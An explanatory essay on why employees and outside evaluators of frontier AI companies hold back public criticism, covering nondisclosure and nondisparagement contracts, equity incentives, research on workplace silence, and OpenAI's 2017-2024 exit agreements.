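# Why AI Researchers and Employees Hold Back Public Criticism of Their Employers and Funders

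## Who knows about AI risks from the inside, and what can limit their speech

Self-censorship is withholding a view or fact one would otherwise state because of the expected consequences. In artificial intelligence, it concerns a fairly small group. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Their employees and contractors, and the few outside researchers they invite in, know things about these systems that nobody else can check. Most of them also depend on the companies for a salary, shares or continued access. Some believe the technology could lead to human extinction, so it matters a good deal whether they say what they know.

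Selective speech means speaking publicly on some matters and staying silent on others, so that each statement may be true but the overall impression is misleading. For example, a safety researcher might give a dozen accurate talks on how her company tests its models without mentioning that it skipped those tests before its latest release, leaving her audience with the false impression that it always runs them.

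### What outsiders cannot see

Once a company sells a model, outsiders can learn a fair amount about it from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They lack these sources for a model that a company runs only for its own staff, who may be using it to write code or help build the next model. Outsiders learn about such a model only when the company chooses to disclose information. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where drug makers must give the US regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies describe a released model's capabilities at about the time of release, but outsiders cannot tell whether internal models go through the same assessment. It also suggests that internal models might run with fewer safety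 constraints, but presents this as speculation because outsiders cannot observe them.

Even after a company releases a model, outsiders may not know what its internal tests found. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A routine internal test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if its safeguards are bypassed, which takes little effort. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Outsiders would have the model and the company's statement, but only people who had seen the results would know that the statement was false.

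In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well the protections worked and how likely various harms were. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share any of it with the public. Those duties have since grown. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice call for reports to regulators on internal AI use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). But those reports are not public, and according to the paper, policymakers and the public are still badly placed to measure the risks.

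Companies have recently given more outsiders internal access. The main example is METR, a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents used inside those companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which allow assessors to see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

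These visits give some idea of how far inside knowledge can differ from what a company publishes. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR had interviewed Anthropic staff and used internal data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. METR compared private and public versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how fast AI development there was speeding up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

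METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers still cannot check most of the grounds for METR's findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) of a "massive information asymmetry" between companies and outside scientists, which she believes keeps those scientists from taking a proper part in discussions of safety standards.

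### Two contracts and one engineer

Suppose that an engineer, Petra, is leaving a fictional company called Halden after three years of testing models there. Halden asks her to sign two agreements that people often confuse. The nondisclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, while the nondisparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if her criticism is based on public facts.

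| What Petra might say in public | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "In March the unreleased model broke into a test network in nine tries out of twenty." | Forbids it | Probably allows it, if she adds no criticism |
| "Halden promised outside testing before every release. Its own website shows that the last release had none. That was irresponsible." | Allows it | Forbids it |
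| "Managers saw the March result and released the model anyway, which was reckless." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "Halden's testing team is the best I have ever worked with." | Allows it | Allows it |

The remark about the website contains no secret, and any journalist could print it, but Petra could not, even though her judgment of Halden is worth more than a journalist's. Bullock and Arnold describe a similar restriction in OpenAI's exit papers, which became a national controversy in May 2024. Former employees would have had to avoid criticising the company indefinitely, even on the basis of publicly known facts. Both contracts still allow praise. A nondisclosure agreement restricts flattering and unflattering facts alike (though the company can always publish the flattering ones itself), whereas a nondisparagement agreement biases everything former employees say in the company's favour.

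Contracts vary in their wording, but US law offers at least one general definition. The *Speak Out Act*, a 2022 statute that deals only with disputes over sexual assault and harassment, defines a nondisparagement clause as one that requires a party "not to make a negative statement about another party" relating to the contract, claim or case. This covers true statements as well as false ones. The act's definition of a nondisclosure clause covers promises to hide the existence of a settlement as well as its contents. An employer can likewise bar people from revealing that they signed a nondisparagement agreement. If Petra had signed a concealed agreement of this kind, she could not even explain why she was declining to comment, and a reporter might reasonably conclude that she had no complaints.

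The boundary in the table is also less firm than it looks. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI, told TIME in June 2024 that broadly worded confidentiality agreements made speaking risky even without a ban on criticism. If "confidential" covers nearly everything Petra learned at work, Halden can argue that her view of its website draws on inside knowledge. Halden might well lose that argument in court, but as Bullock and Arnold point out, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a person from speaking even if the lawsuit would fail.

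### Why some secrecy is legitimate

There are good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. For example, a full account of how a model got into Petra's test network would help anyone who wanted to get into a real one, and a training method that took years to develop would be very valuable to a competitor. Anthropic also told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers", a reason more specific to AI. Someone who thinks the technology is already moving too fast has reason to want that information withheld too.

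The companies' critics largely accept this. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for open criticism as long as trade secrets stay protected. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without punishment. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, but still expects redactions for intellectual property.

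Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, went further and objected to the 2024 letter itself. He wrote that safety work depends on everyone knowing that the safety staff "will keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His objection has some merit, since an engineer who expects to read about a mistake in the newspaper may stop reporting mistakes to the safety team. TIME replied that the argument depends in part on the company's leaders behaving responsibly, which recent events at OpenAI had called into question.

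The company usually decides what counts as confidential. A deletion can both protect a trade secret and remove the support for an unwelcome finding, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it served without seeing the deleted passage. Evaluators have negotiated partial remedies that ordinary employees don't have. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

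These reasons support only nondisclosure agreements. Petra's remark about the website would not help an attacker or a competitor, so a company that wants to forbid it needs a different reason, such as preventing further conflict after a dispute or protecting its reputation.

### Five kinds of limit

The limits on what people say can be sorted into five kinds: contract, money, permission, relationships and influence, and a person's own judgment that a matter is not worth raising. Contracts get most of the attention, perhaps because they leave documents, but a person who has signed nothing can still have reasons to keep quiet.

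The money at stake is salary, grants and above all equity, since AI companies pay partly in shares or in rights to a share of profits. Employees earn equity over time, and the part they have already earned is called vested. If Halden promised Petra 4,000 shares in equal yearly portions over four years, 3,000 have vested after three years, and she gives up the other 1,000 if she leaves then. She will think of the 3,000 as pay for work she has already done, so threatening to take them is different from withholding a bonus. The sums can be very large. Saunders told TIME that giving an interview might cost him "vested equity worth millions of dollars". Researchers outside the companies may own no shares but still worry about whether a grant will be renewed.

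Employees may also need approval to speak to a reporter or publish a paper. Such a rule can limit speech without forbidding any particular opinion, because a manager can delay a paper until it no longer matters by asking for another round of changes. Outside assessors work under similar rules. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to attest.

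Relationships and influence are harder to document. Had Petra stayed, she might have kept her criticism private so that managers would keep inviting her to the meetings where they decide on releases. Employees who criticize their company publicly can lose this internal influence, the ability to change its decisions from within, and sometimes their jobs as well. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, and the researchers said their dismissal would make others afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

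The last kind requires no threat. Petra notices that a published chart makes a test result look slightly better than it was, thinks of the awkward conversation that would follow if she said so, and decides that the chart is not important enough. Her speaking threshold is how important a matter must seem before she thinks raising it is worth the trouble. Her silence counts as self-censorship only if some expected trouble tipped her decision, so it doesn't count if she would not have bothered to mention the chart even to a stranger on a train.

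Some employees stay silent because they doubt that speaking up would change anything, and research on ordinary workplaces suggests that this deserves as much attention as fear. SIOP, a professional society for organisational psychologists, notes some evidence that such apathy is more common than fear among employees who do not speak up. It is unclear whether this holds in AI companies, where staff often believe the stakes are enormous.

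Different kinds of limits can also combine. When an employer enforces a nondisparagement agreement by threatening vested equity, the limit is both contractual and financial. Cancelling the agreement would remove the threat to the equity, but it would not restore a colleague's trust or persuade Petra that the chart was worth a fight.

### Silence and disagreement

A person who says nothing about a danger may not believe in it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014), a review of the research on speaking up at work, defines silence as withholding a concern or an idea, so someone with nothing to say is not silent in that sense. People who complain that AI researchers are keeping quiet can easily forget that the researchers may not believe in the danger, particularly if they find it obvious themselves.

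Inside knowledge can also reassure people. METR's evaluators saw far more of Anthropic's evidence than the public did, and they agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed on some points. Two employees can therefore read the same internal report and reach different conclusions, and one may stay quiet because the report did not worry them.

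It is hard to tell from employees' silence alone how many of them are worried. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees voice a certain worry in public. Those 20 may be the only ones who have it, or 500 may have it and only one in 25 speaks. The public sees 20 people either way, because the number who speak depends on both how many are worried and what share of them speak. Distinguishing the two cases requires separate evidence about one of these factors, such as an anonymous survey or a change in what people say once a contract no longer binds them.

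The 2024 letter contains a little evidence of this. Five of its thirteen signers worked at an AI company at the time, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. These four had a concern and a reason not to put their names to it. The letter cannot show how many of their colleagues shared that concern but did not sign, or how many read the letter and disagreed.

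## Why people hold back criticism that seems less important than other concerns

A simple model covers decisions like Petra's about the flattering chart at Halden. A person speaks if

importance × difference > cost

Importance is how much a problem matters to an employee. Difference is the share of the problem that her speaking would remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). Loss is everything she expects to give up by speaking. Her speaking threshold, the importance at which she would speak, is the loss divided by the difference. If the loss is 5, the threshold is 5 when speaking would remove the whole problem and 20 when it would remove only a quarter. Nobody measures worries in such units, so these numbers only illustrate how the quantities interact.

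### Five concerns

Suppose Petra has five concerns about Halden. Raising any one of them would fix the problem but do her 5 units of harm.

| Petra's concern | Importance | Does she raise it? | Does she raise it if she sees half the importance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published chart flatters a test result | 1 | No | No (0.5) |
| Bug reports from the testing team wait for weeks | 2 | No | No (1) |
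| A manager shortened a safety test and recorded no reason | 3 | No | No (1.5) |
| Halden skipped the outside testing it had promised | 8 | Yes | No (4) |
| Managers released a model they knew to be dangerous | 20 | Yes | Yes (10) |

In the third column, Petra raises two concerns and keeps back three, which have a combined importance of 6. But she owns shares in Halden, and bad news would lower their value. If that leads her to see every problem as half as important as it is, she raises only the last concern and keeps back the other four, which have a combined importance of 14. She may not feel that she is hiding anything, because by her own estimate the skipped testing matters less than the trouble of mentioning it.

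Small concerns add up across a workforce. If a hundred employees each withhold a different concern of importance 2, the total is 200, ten times the importance of the dangerous release that Petra reveals. If they all noticed the same slow bug reports, though, Halden has only one problem of importance 2. Separate facts can also matter more together than apart. Suppose one engineer knows that a manager shortened a test, and another knows that the monitoring software was off that week. Each may reasonably consider her own fact minor, and if neither mentions it, nobody learns that the model ran for days without a full test or monitoring.

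### What office workers do not raise

Interviews with office workers fit the model fairly well. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals, all of whom were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four recalled at least one concern that they had thought important but felt unable to raise with a boss, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

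Many of the concerns they kept to themselves were ordinary. The most common, mentioned by 37.5%, was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, followed by problems with how the organisation worked, at 35%. A man at a not-for-profit said that when his colleagues saw holes in the research process, "we generally don't say anything to the directors". Other concerns were more serious: 20% mentioned ethics or fairness, and 17.5% harassment or abuse. One man in finance thought he had a moral duty to speak up for a colleague whom the firm was easing out, but he did nothing because he expected to lose his job or his standing. This fits the model, in which people hold back even serious concerns if they expect speaking up to harm them enough.

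Milliken and colleagues also sorted the reasons people gave. Most people gave several, so the shares overlap.

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Cost |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | Cost |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% | Difference |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | Cost |
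| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% | Cost |

Only four people separate the top of this table from the bottom, so the order means little. Punishment was one reason among several, so a company could promise never to dismiss a critic and still leave most of these reasons in place. Later work supports the third row. Morrison and two co-authors linked silence to a feeling of powerlessness in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, which NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* summarises.

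The interviewees in the study by Milliken and colleagues were few, fairly young and talking from memory. The researchers thought that business students would like to appear outspoken, so the students' answers probably understate how often they kept quiet. A survey by the business school Hult Ashridge also gives some evidence that people speak up only when a concern seems serious enough. According to a second-hand summary in Culture Plus Consulting's *The risks of speaking up at work*, employees were more likely to raise malpractice or unethical conduct than to challenge ways of working or offer ideas.

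### Saving goodwill for larger fights

People sometimes hold back criticism of one problem because they also care about other problems. Goodwill at work is limited, and a person who uses it up objecting to a chart may not have it when managers are about to release a dangerous model. "We have to be careful about the battles we choose to fight," one interviewee said, because he had seen colleagues fall out of favour and get bad assignments.

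Milliken and colleagues call this goodwill social capital, meaning the trust a person has built up with others and can draw on to get things done. They speculate that one complaint could use it up. Colleagues might start to see the person as a complainer and hear her next question as an attack. They might then leave her out of discussions and help her less, so her work would suffer and she would lose even more credibility. One research engineer kept quiet because a partner at his firm gave him "access to a lot of information". Safety researchers at an AI company depend on similar favours.

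Suppose Petra is staying at Halden after all, and thinks there is a 50% chance that a matter of importance 20 will come up next year. She expects that complaining now would halve the effect of whatever she says then. That gives her a 50% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 5, which raises her threshold for speaking today from 5 to 10. The skipped outside testing has an importance of only 8, so she doesn't mention it. She is no more timid or selfish than before, but she wants to keep her influence for a more important safety problem that might come up.

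Loyalty to colleagues can also keep people quiet. A complaint about a badly run test first affects whoever ran it, who may be the person at Halden who cares most about testing. Petra may also worry about who will quote her. She thinks that safety testing is worthwhile and that Halden does it badly, but her remark could be used by people who consider the whole field a sham, or by a manager who wants to cut its budget. This risk is a stronger reason to avoid public criticism the more she values the field.

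### Rules that people stop testing

Silence is often less deliberate than Petra's arithmetic suggests. Some people may not weigh the outcomes of speaking up at all. Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to weighing expected outcomes, but noted that fear distorts this judgment, because frightened people recall stories that confirm their fear and so overestimate the danger.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews for the first study, more than 230 employees at every level of a multinational high-tech company described times when they had or had not spoken up to someone above them (Edmondson, *The importance of psychological safety*, HR Magazine). They held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news, although a manager would presumably welcome a good idea.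 The second study surveyed other people to see whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere. The last two developed survey measures of five beliefs, which helped predict silence even after accounting for other known influences.

One of the five beliefs is that speaking up harms a career. Another is that managers feel they own current practices and will take criticism of those practices personally. A third is that nobody should raise a problem without proof or a solution. People worried about advanced AI can rarely meet that standard, because proof of a danger may come only when an accident happens, and nobody has a full solution. An engineer who follows this rule will keep most of her worries about future models to herself, however important she thinks they are.

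Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, found that reluctance to speak may feel less like fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness". People who have absorbed a rule that speaking up is inappropriate no longer check it against the boss they actually have. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations and found that members of a team or organisation tend to share these beliefs. The shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how they saw their manager's openness and the organisation's climate. Knoll and colleagues argue that newcomers can pick up the beliefs from a team and also unlearn them, though their survey did not follow anyone over time. If they are right,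 a company that announces an open-door policy may hear little criticism for a while, because its staff are still following a rule they learned under an earlier manager or at school.

### Money and the importance people see

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. In the model, it makes a criticism seem less important, whereas a threat makes the criticism riskier to voice. Outsiders can't easily distinguish the two, since an employee with valuable shares may recognize a problem but keep quiet to protect the shares, or may sincerely decide that the problem is minor.

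The best-known study of equity and silence is about accounting fraud. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose an employee holds 5,000 options to buy at $10, and false accounts are keeping the share price at $14. Her options are worth $20,000 if she can use them now. If the truth came out and the price fell to $9, they would be worth nothing to her that day.

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) concluded that firms discourage whistleblowing by granting ordinary employees stock options, which give them a reason to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2017), they examined 663 firms that faced lawsuits over financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these firms granted 14% more options than firms that were not accused, and their grants fell by 32% once the misreporting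 stopped. Among the accused firms, those that no whistleblower exposed had granted 78% more options than those that a whistleblower exposed.

The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't show what any employee knew or why they said nothing. For example, a firm might grant more options because it is growing fast, and fast growth might also make it harder for staff to notice false accounts. Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. The evidence supports the modest claim that employee equity and silence go together in firms that misreport.

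Employees nonetheless play an important part in exposing fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Dyck and colleagues attribute the differences between groups partly to access to information and partly to money and reputation. They found that the reputational rewards were generally weak, except for journalists. Milliken and colleagues, summing up earlier research, write that whistleblowers typically suffer in their careers and personal lives.

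A study of frauds that came to light can't count the employees who knew of a fraud and never spoke. But if an accountant with access to the books would gain little by speaking and could lose her career, she will have a high threshold for reporting even a crime.

### Waiting for someone else

Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about a time they had kept quiet about a problem, 26 said that other employees knew of it and were also uncomfortable raising it. When several people know about a problem, each can reason that someone else will speak, so wider knowledge of the problem may not make it more likely to come out.

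Suppose the dangerous release has an importance of 20, speaking out does 5 units of harm to the speaker, and one person speaking is enough to stop the release. If only Petra knows, she speaks. If others know too, her speaking makes a difference only if all of them would have stayed silent, so speaking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of that is above 5/20, or a quarter. If everyone reasons this way and the group settles where each person is equally willing to speak or stay silent, each person faces a one-in-four chance that all the others stay silent.

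With two people, each stays silent 25% of the time, and both stay silent about 6% of the time. With five people, each stays silent about 71% of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 18%. With fifty, that chance is about 24%. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. People who talk to one another can escape it by speaking out together, which also spreads the burden, as the signers of the 2024 open letter did.

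### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues from such mechanisms that an AI company could risk destroying the world even if nearly everyone who worked there opposed doing so. It starts from the premise that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no compensating benefit, and the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Someone who cared only about the company's finances would take the 10% chance. Employees presumably would not, so the essay discusses what could overrule them.

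The essay's first answer is selective hiring. Suppose the true danger is 10%, but people's estimates vary. If the company hires only people who estimate it at 1% or 2%, its staff will sincerely believe that going ahead is right. Nobody has to plan this, because worried people may not apply. The second answer is dismissal. If the company replaces anyone who objects with someone who complies, the gamble goes ahead, and each employee can conclude that objecting makes no difference, even though all of them together could stop it. The essay adds that the company loses time and skill when it replaces people, and advises people to refuse anyway. The third answer is to divide up information so that nobody knows enough to see the risk, as with the two engineers, the shortened test and the missing monitoring.

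The essay offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim to know how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee who writes as leogao replied with some guesses. Leogao called selective hiring "very real" because many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many who care a great deal become stressed and leave. The vast majority of those who remain, leogao wrote, don't take the danger seriously. But leogao doubted that divided information explains much, and said that people don't really get fired for caring about extinction, apart from one complicated case. OpenAI later dismissed safety researchers, so this last judgment may need revising.

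Selection complicates the model because a company's employees can voice less criticism without any of them becoming less honest. When worried employees resign, the people who stay may have few concerns to censor.

Another commenter thought the essay missed something at least as important. Staff often believe their company's survival makes the world safer, because a less careful company would take its place if it went bankrupt. They may then sincerely support a risky decision and see public criticism as helping a worse competitor. This belief can be correct, and the commenter was unsure how often it is wrong. Still, it is worrying that people at so many AI companies believe it of their own employer, because they cannot all be right.

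### How far this carries over to AI companies

None of the four workplace studies looked at an AI company. Milliken and colleagues asked about speaking to a boss, as did Detert and Edmondson. People are presumably more reluctant to criticise their employer in public, but someone who is silent in public may still be arguing loudly in meetings. The two fraud studies concern illegal acts that leave false figures behind, while releasing an AI model too early may break no law, and people may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

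Equity probably matters at least as much in AI, given the sums involved. But leogao estimates that many senior people at OpenAI no longer work for the money, and that capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years. This is one employee's guess. Even if it is right, other motives, such as wanting to take part in something important, could still lead people to overlook problems.

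The largest difference may be what AI employees think is at stake. Fearing a catastrophe gives people more reason to speak up about anything that bears on it, but also more reason to save their goodwill. In the earlier example, Petra was saving her goodwill for a fight of importance 20. If she is saving it for a decision that might determine whether humanity survives, with an importance of 200, her expected loss from complaining today rises from 5 to 50. Adding the separate loss of 5 from the original example brings the total to 55, so even the dangerous release is no longer worth mentioning.

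### When choosing one's battles is right

Even so, choosing one's battles is often sensible. Managers stop listening to a person who objects to everything, and Petra would be foolish to object to a chart if that lost her the chance to stop a dangerous release. The argument works best when speaking would leave other people worse off, as it would if Petra lost the ability to prevent harm. It doesn't justify her silence if she would lose only the value of her shares, although the two losses are easy to confuse when she faces both.

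Holding back minor criticism to save goodwill for a more important dispute fails if the employee never uses that goodwill. If she always expects a bigger dispute later, she will never think it is the right time to raise the problem at hand. The strategy also fails if the small problems are early signs of the large one. A company that makes a chart look better than the data justify this year may shorten a test the next, and someone who compares each step only with the one before may never see anything large enough to fight about. Even when saving goodwill is right for each person, it can fail for the group, because a hundred people who each hold back minor criticism together withhold a great deal of it. Safety researchers also disagree about whether influence inside a company is worth public silence at all.

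Petra could guard against some of this by writing down, before she owns any shares, what would make her speak. That would help with the large concerns, but for the small ones it is probably more useful to reduce the downside of speaking up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports that the more courage people think an act requires, the less often anyone does it, so a company that relies on courage will hear few concerns. Milliken and colleagues suggest an ombudsman outside the chain of command who keeps names confidential. If that cut the downside for Petra from 5 to 1.5, she would report four of her five concerns, at least inside the company, and hold back only the one about the chart.

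## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2017 to 2024

For about five years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and warned them that if they refused they could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from revealing its terms. Few outsiders knew of it until 17 May 2024, when Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, in which the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) described a copy she had seen. Five days later, Vox published a second article along with the documents.

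OpenAI had departing employees promise not to disparage it before it began threatening their equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2024, traces the agreements back to at least 2017. One person who worked at OpenAI that year, when it was a nonprofit and had no shares to give, replied that their exit agreement contained no threat to equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019.

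### What employees signed

OpenAI gave employees part of their pay as units, which entitled them to a share of the company's profits. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. If a departing employee didn't sign a "general release of claims" within 60 days, OpenAI could cancel all her units, including vested ones, and make her return any payouts she had received since leaving.

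A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened, so an employee who read this clause would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add any terms it liked, as long as they didn't affect a few legal and financial rights it had agreed to leave alone.

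The full text came with the exit papers. In a separation letter from 2024, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that signing within 60 days was a condition of keeping vested units. These are the most important terms of the release itself:

| Paragraph | Term | Effect on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps her vested units | She gains nothing that she had not already earned |
| 10 | She keeps the terms secret "now and forever" | She cannot explain why she is silent |
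| 11 | If she breaks the agreement, OpenAI can claim damages, legal fees and her units | She can still lose the units after signing |
| 14 | She makes no disparaging statements about OpenAI | She cannot safely criticise it, even from public facts |
| 19 | Only a document signed by both sides can change the agreement | She cannot rely on a friendly reassurance |
| 24 | The release lapses unless she signs within seven days | She has little time to find a lawyer |

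Companies that want promises from departing staff usually offer extra severance pay in return. OpenAI instead offered to let them keep vested equity, which they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Paragraph 14 has no end date, so Piper described it as a ban for life. It covers "disparaging" and "derogatory" statements as well as defamatory ones, and it also protects OpenAI's officers, employees and shareholders. The ban applies only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could argue that she had criticised a safety test in order to improve it. But she would probably have to argue this before a private arbitrator, and might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees if she lost.

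The secrecy clause let the departing employee tell the terms to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family. She was also liable if her husband, for example, then told a friend.

The release still let signers give information to government agencies, discuss sexual harassment, and exercise their rights under US labour law to act together with colleagues. But they gave up any money they might win through an agency's case, a kind of term that whistleblowers later raised with the US securities regulator. None of these exceptions clearly covered an interview about AI safety.

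### A week to decide

People had less time to sign than the 60 days stated in the separation letter, because the release lapsed after seven. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. One employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks. A representative wrote back that refusing to sign "could impact your equity", and added that "we're just doing things by the book".

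Most people gave in, according to Vox. After one person consulted a lawyer instead, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and warned him that he might never be able to sell them. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any market, so employees could sell only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that the company organised or approved. The Aestas agreement let the company's manager decide who could take part, and OpenAI told him that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

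### Kokotajlo refuses, Saunders signs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to building artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the release. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the units he was giving up accounted for at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant he had given up about $85 for every $15 the family still had.

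He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", but that he was not yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He also didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Even after refusing, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

simeon_c began the discussion by suggesting that people who fund AI safety work give Kokotajlo some money, to reward him and encourage others to refuse. Another reader thought the money would do more good in a lawsuit against OpenAI, because a ruling that the company could not take vested equity would help every former employee, while compensation would help only those who heard about it and were brave enough to count on it.

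William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned two months before Kokotajlo and signed the exit agreement to keep the right to sell his equity, according to TIME. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". By June 2024 OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, and he decided to speak, although he thought he might still lose his equity. He told TIME that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability", which OpenAI could easily have called disparaging.

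Kokotajlo accepted the loss of all his equity before he knew what he wanted to say, so later criticism put no more of it at risk. Saunders kept his units and risked losing them whenever he criticised the company. Because paragraph 11 applied to any breach, a mild complaint could endanger the same millions as an accusation that OpenAI was hiding a dangerous model. The agreement therefore discouraged small criticisms most.

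In August 2024, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. The release he had refused to sign lists "staffing" among the things a former employee must keep confidential.

### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

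Altman apologised on X the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but acknowledged that its exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Kwon told employees that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier, and took the blame for not catching it sooner.

The documents that Vox published four days after Altman's apology made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which contains the cancellation clause, on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on its signature page are his. Kwon signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, the company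 did not answer directly.

Altman's signature is fairly weak evidence of what he knew. The cancellation clause is around page 50 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives often sign such agreements on a lawyer's advice. The clause also mentions only a release of claims, so even if he read it, he would not have learned that OpenAI was demanding silence. The evidence about Kwon is stronger. His letter is short and states in one plain sentence that people must sign to keep their vested units. OpenAI had put the threat in writing at least thirteen months before Altman apologised for it.

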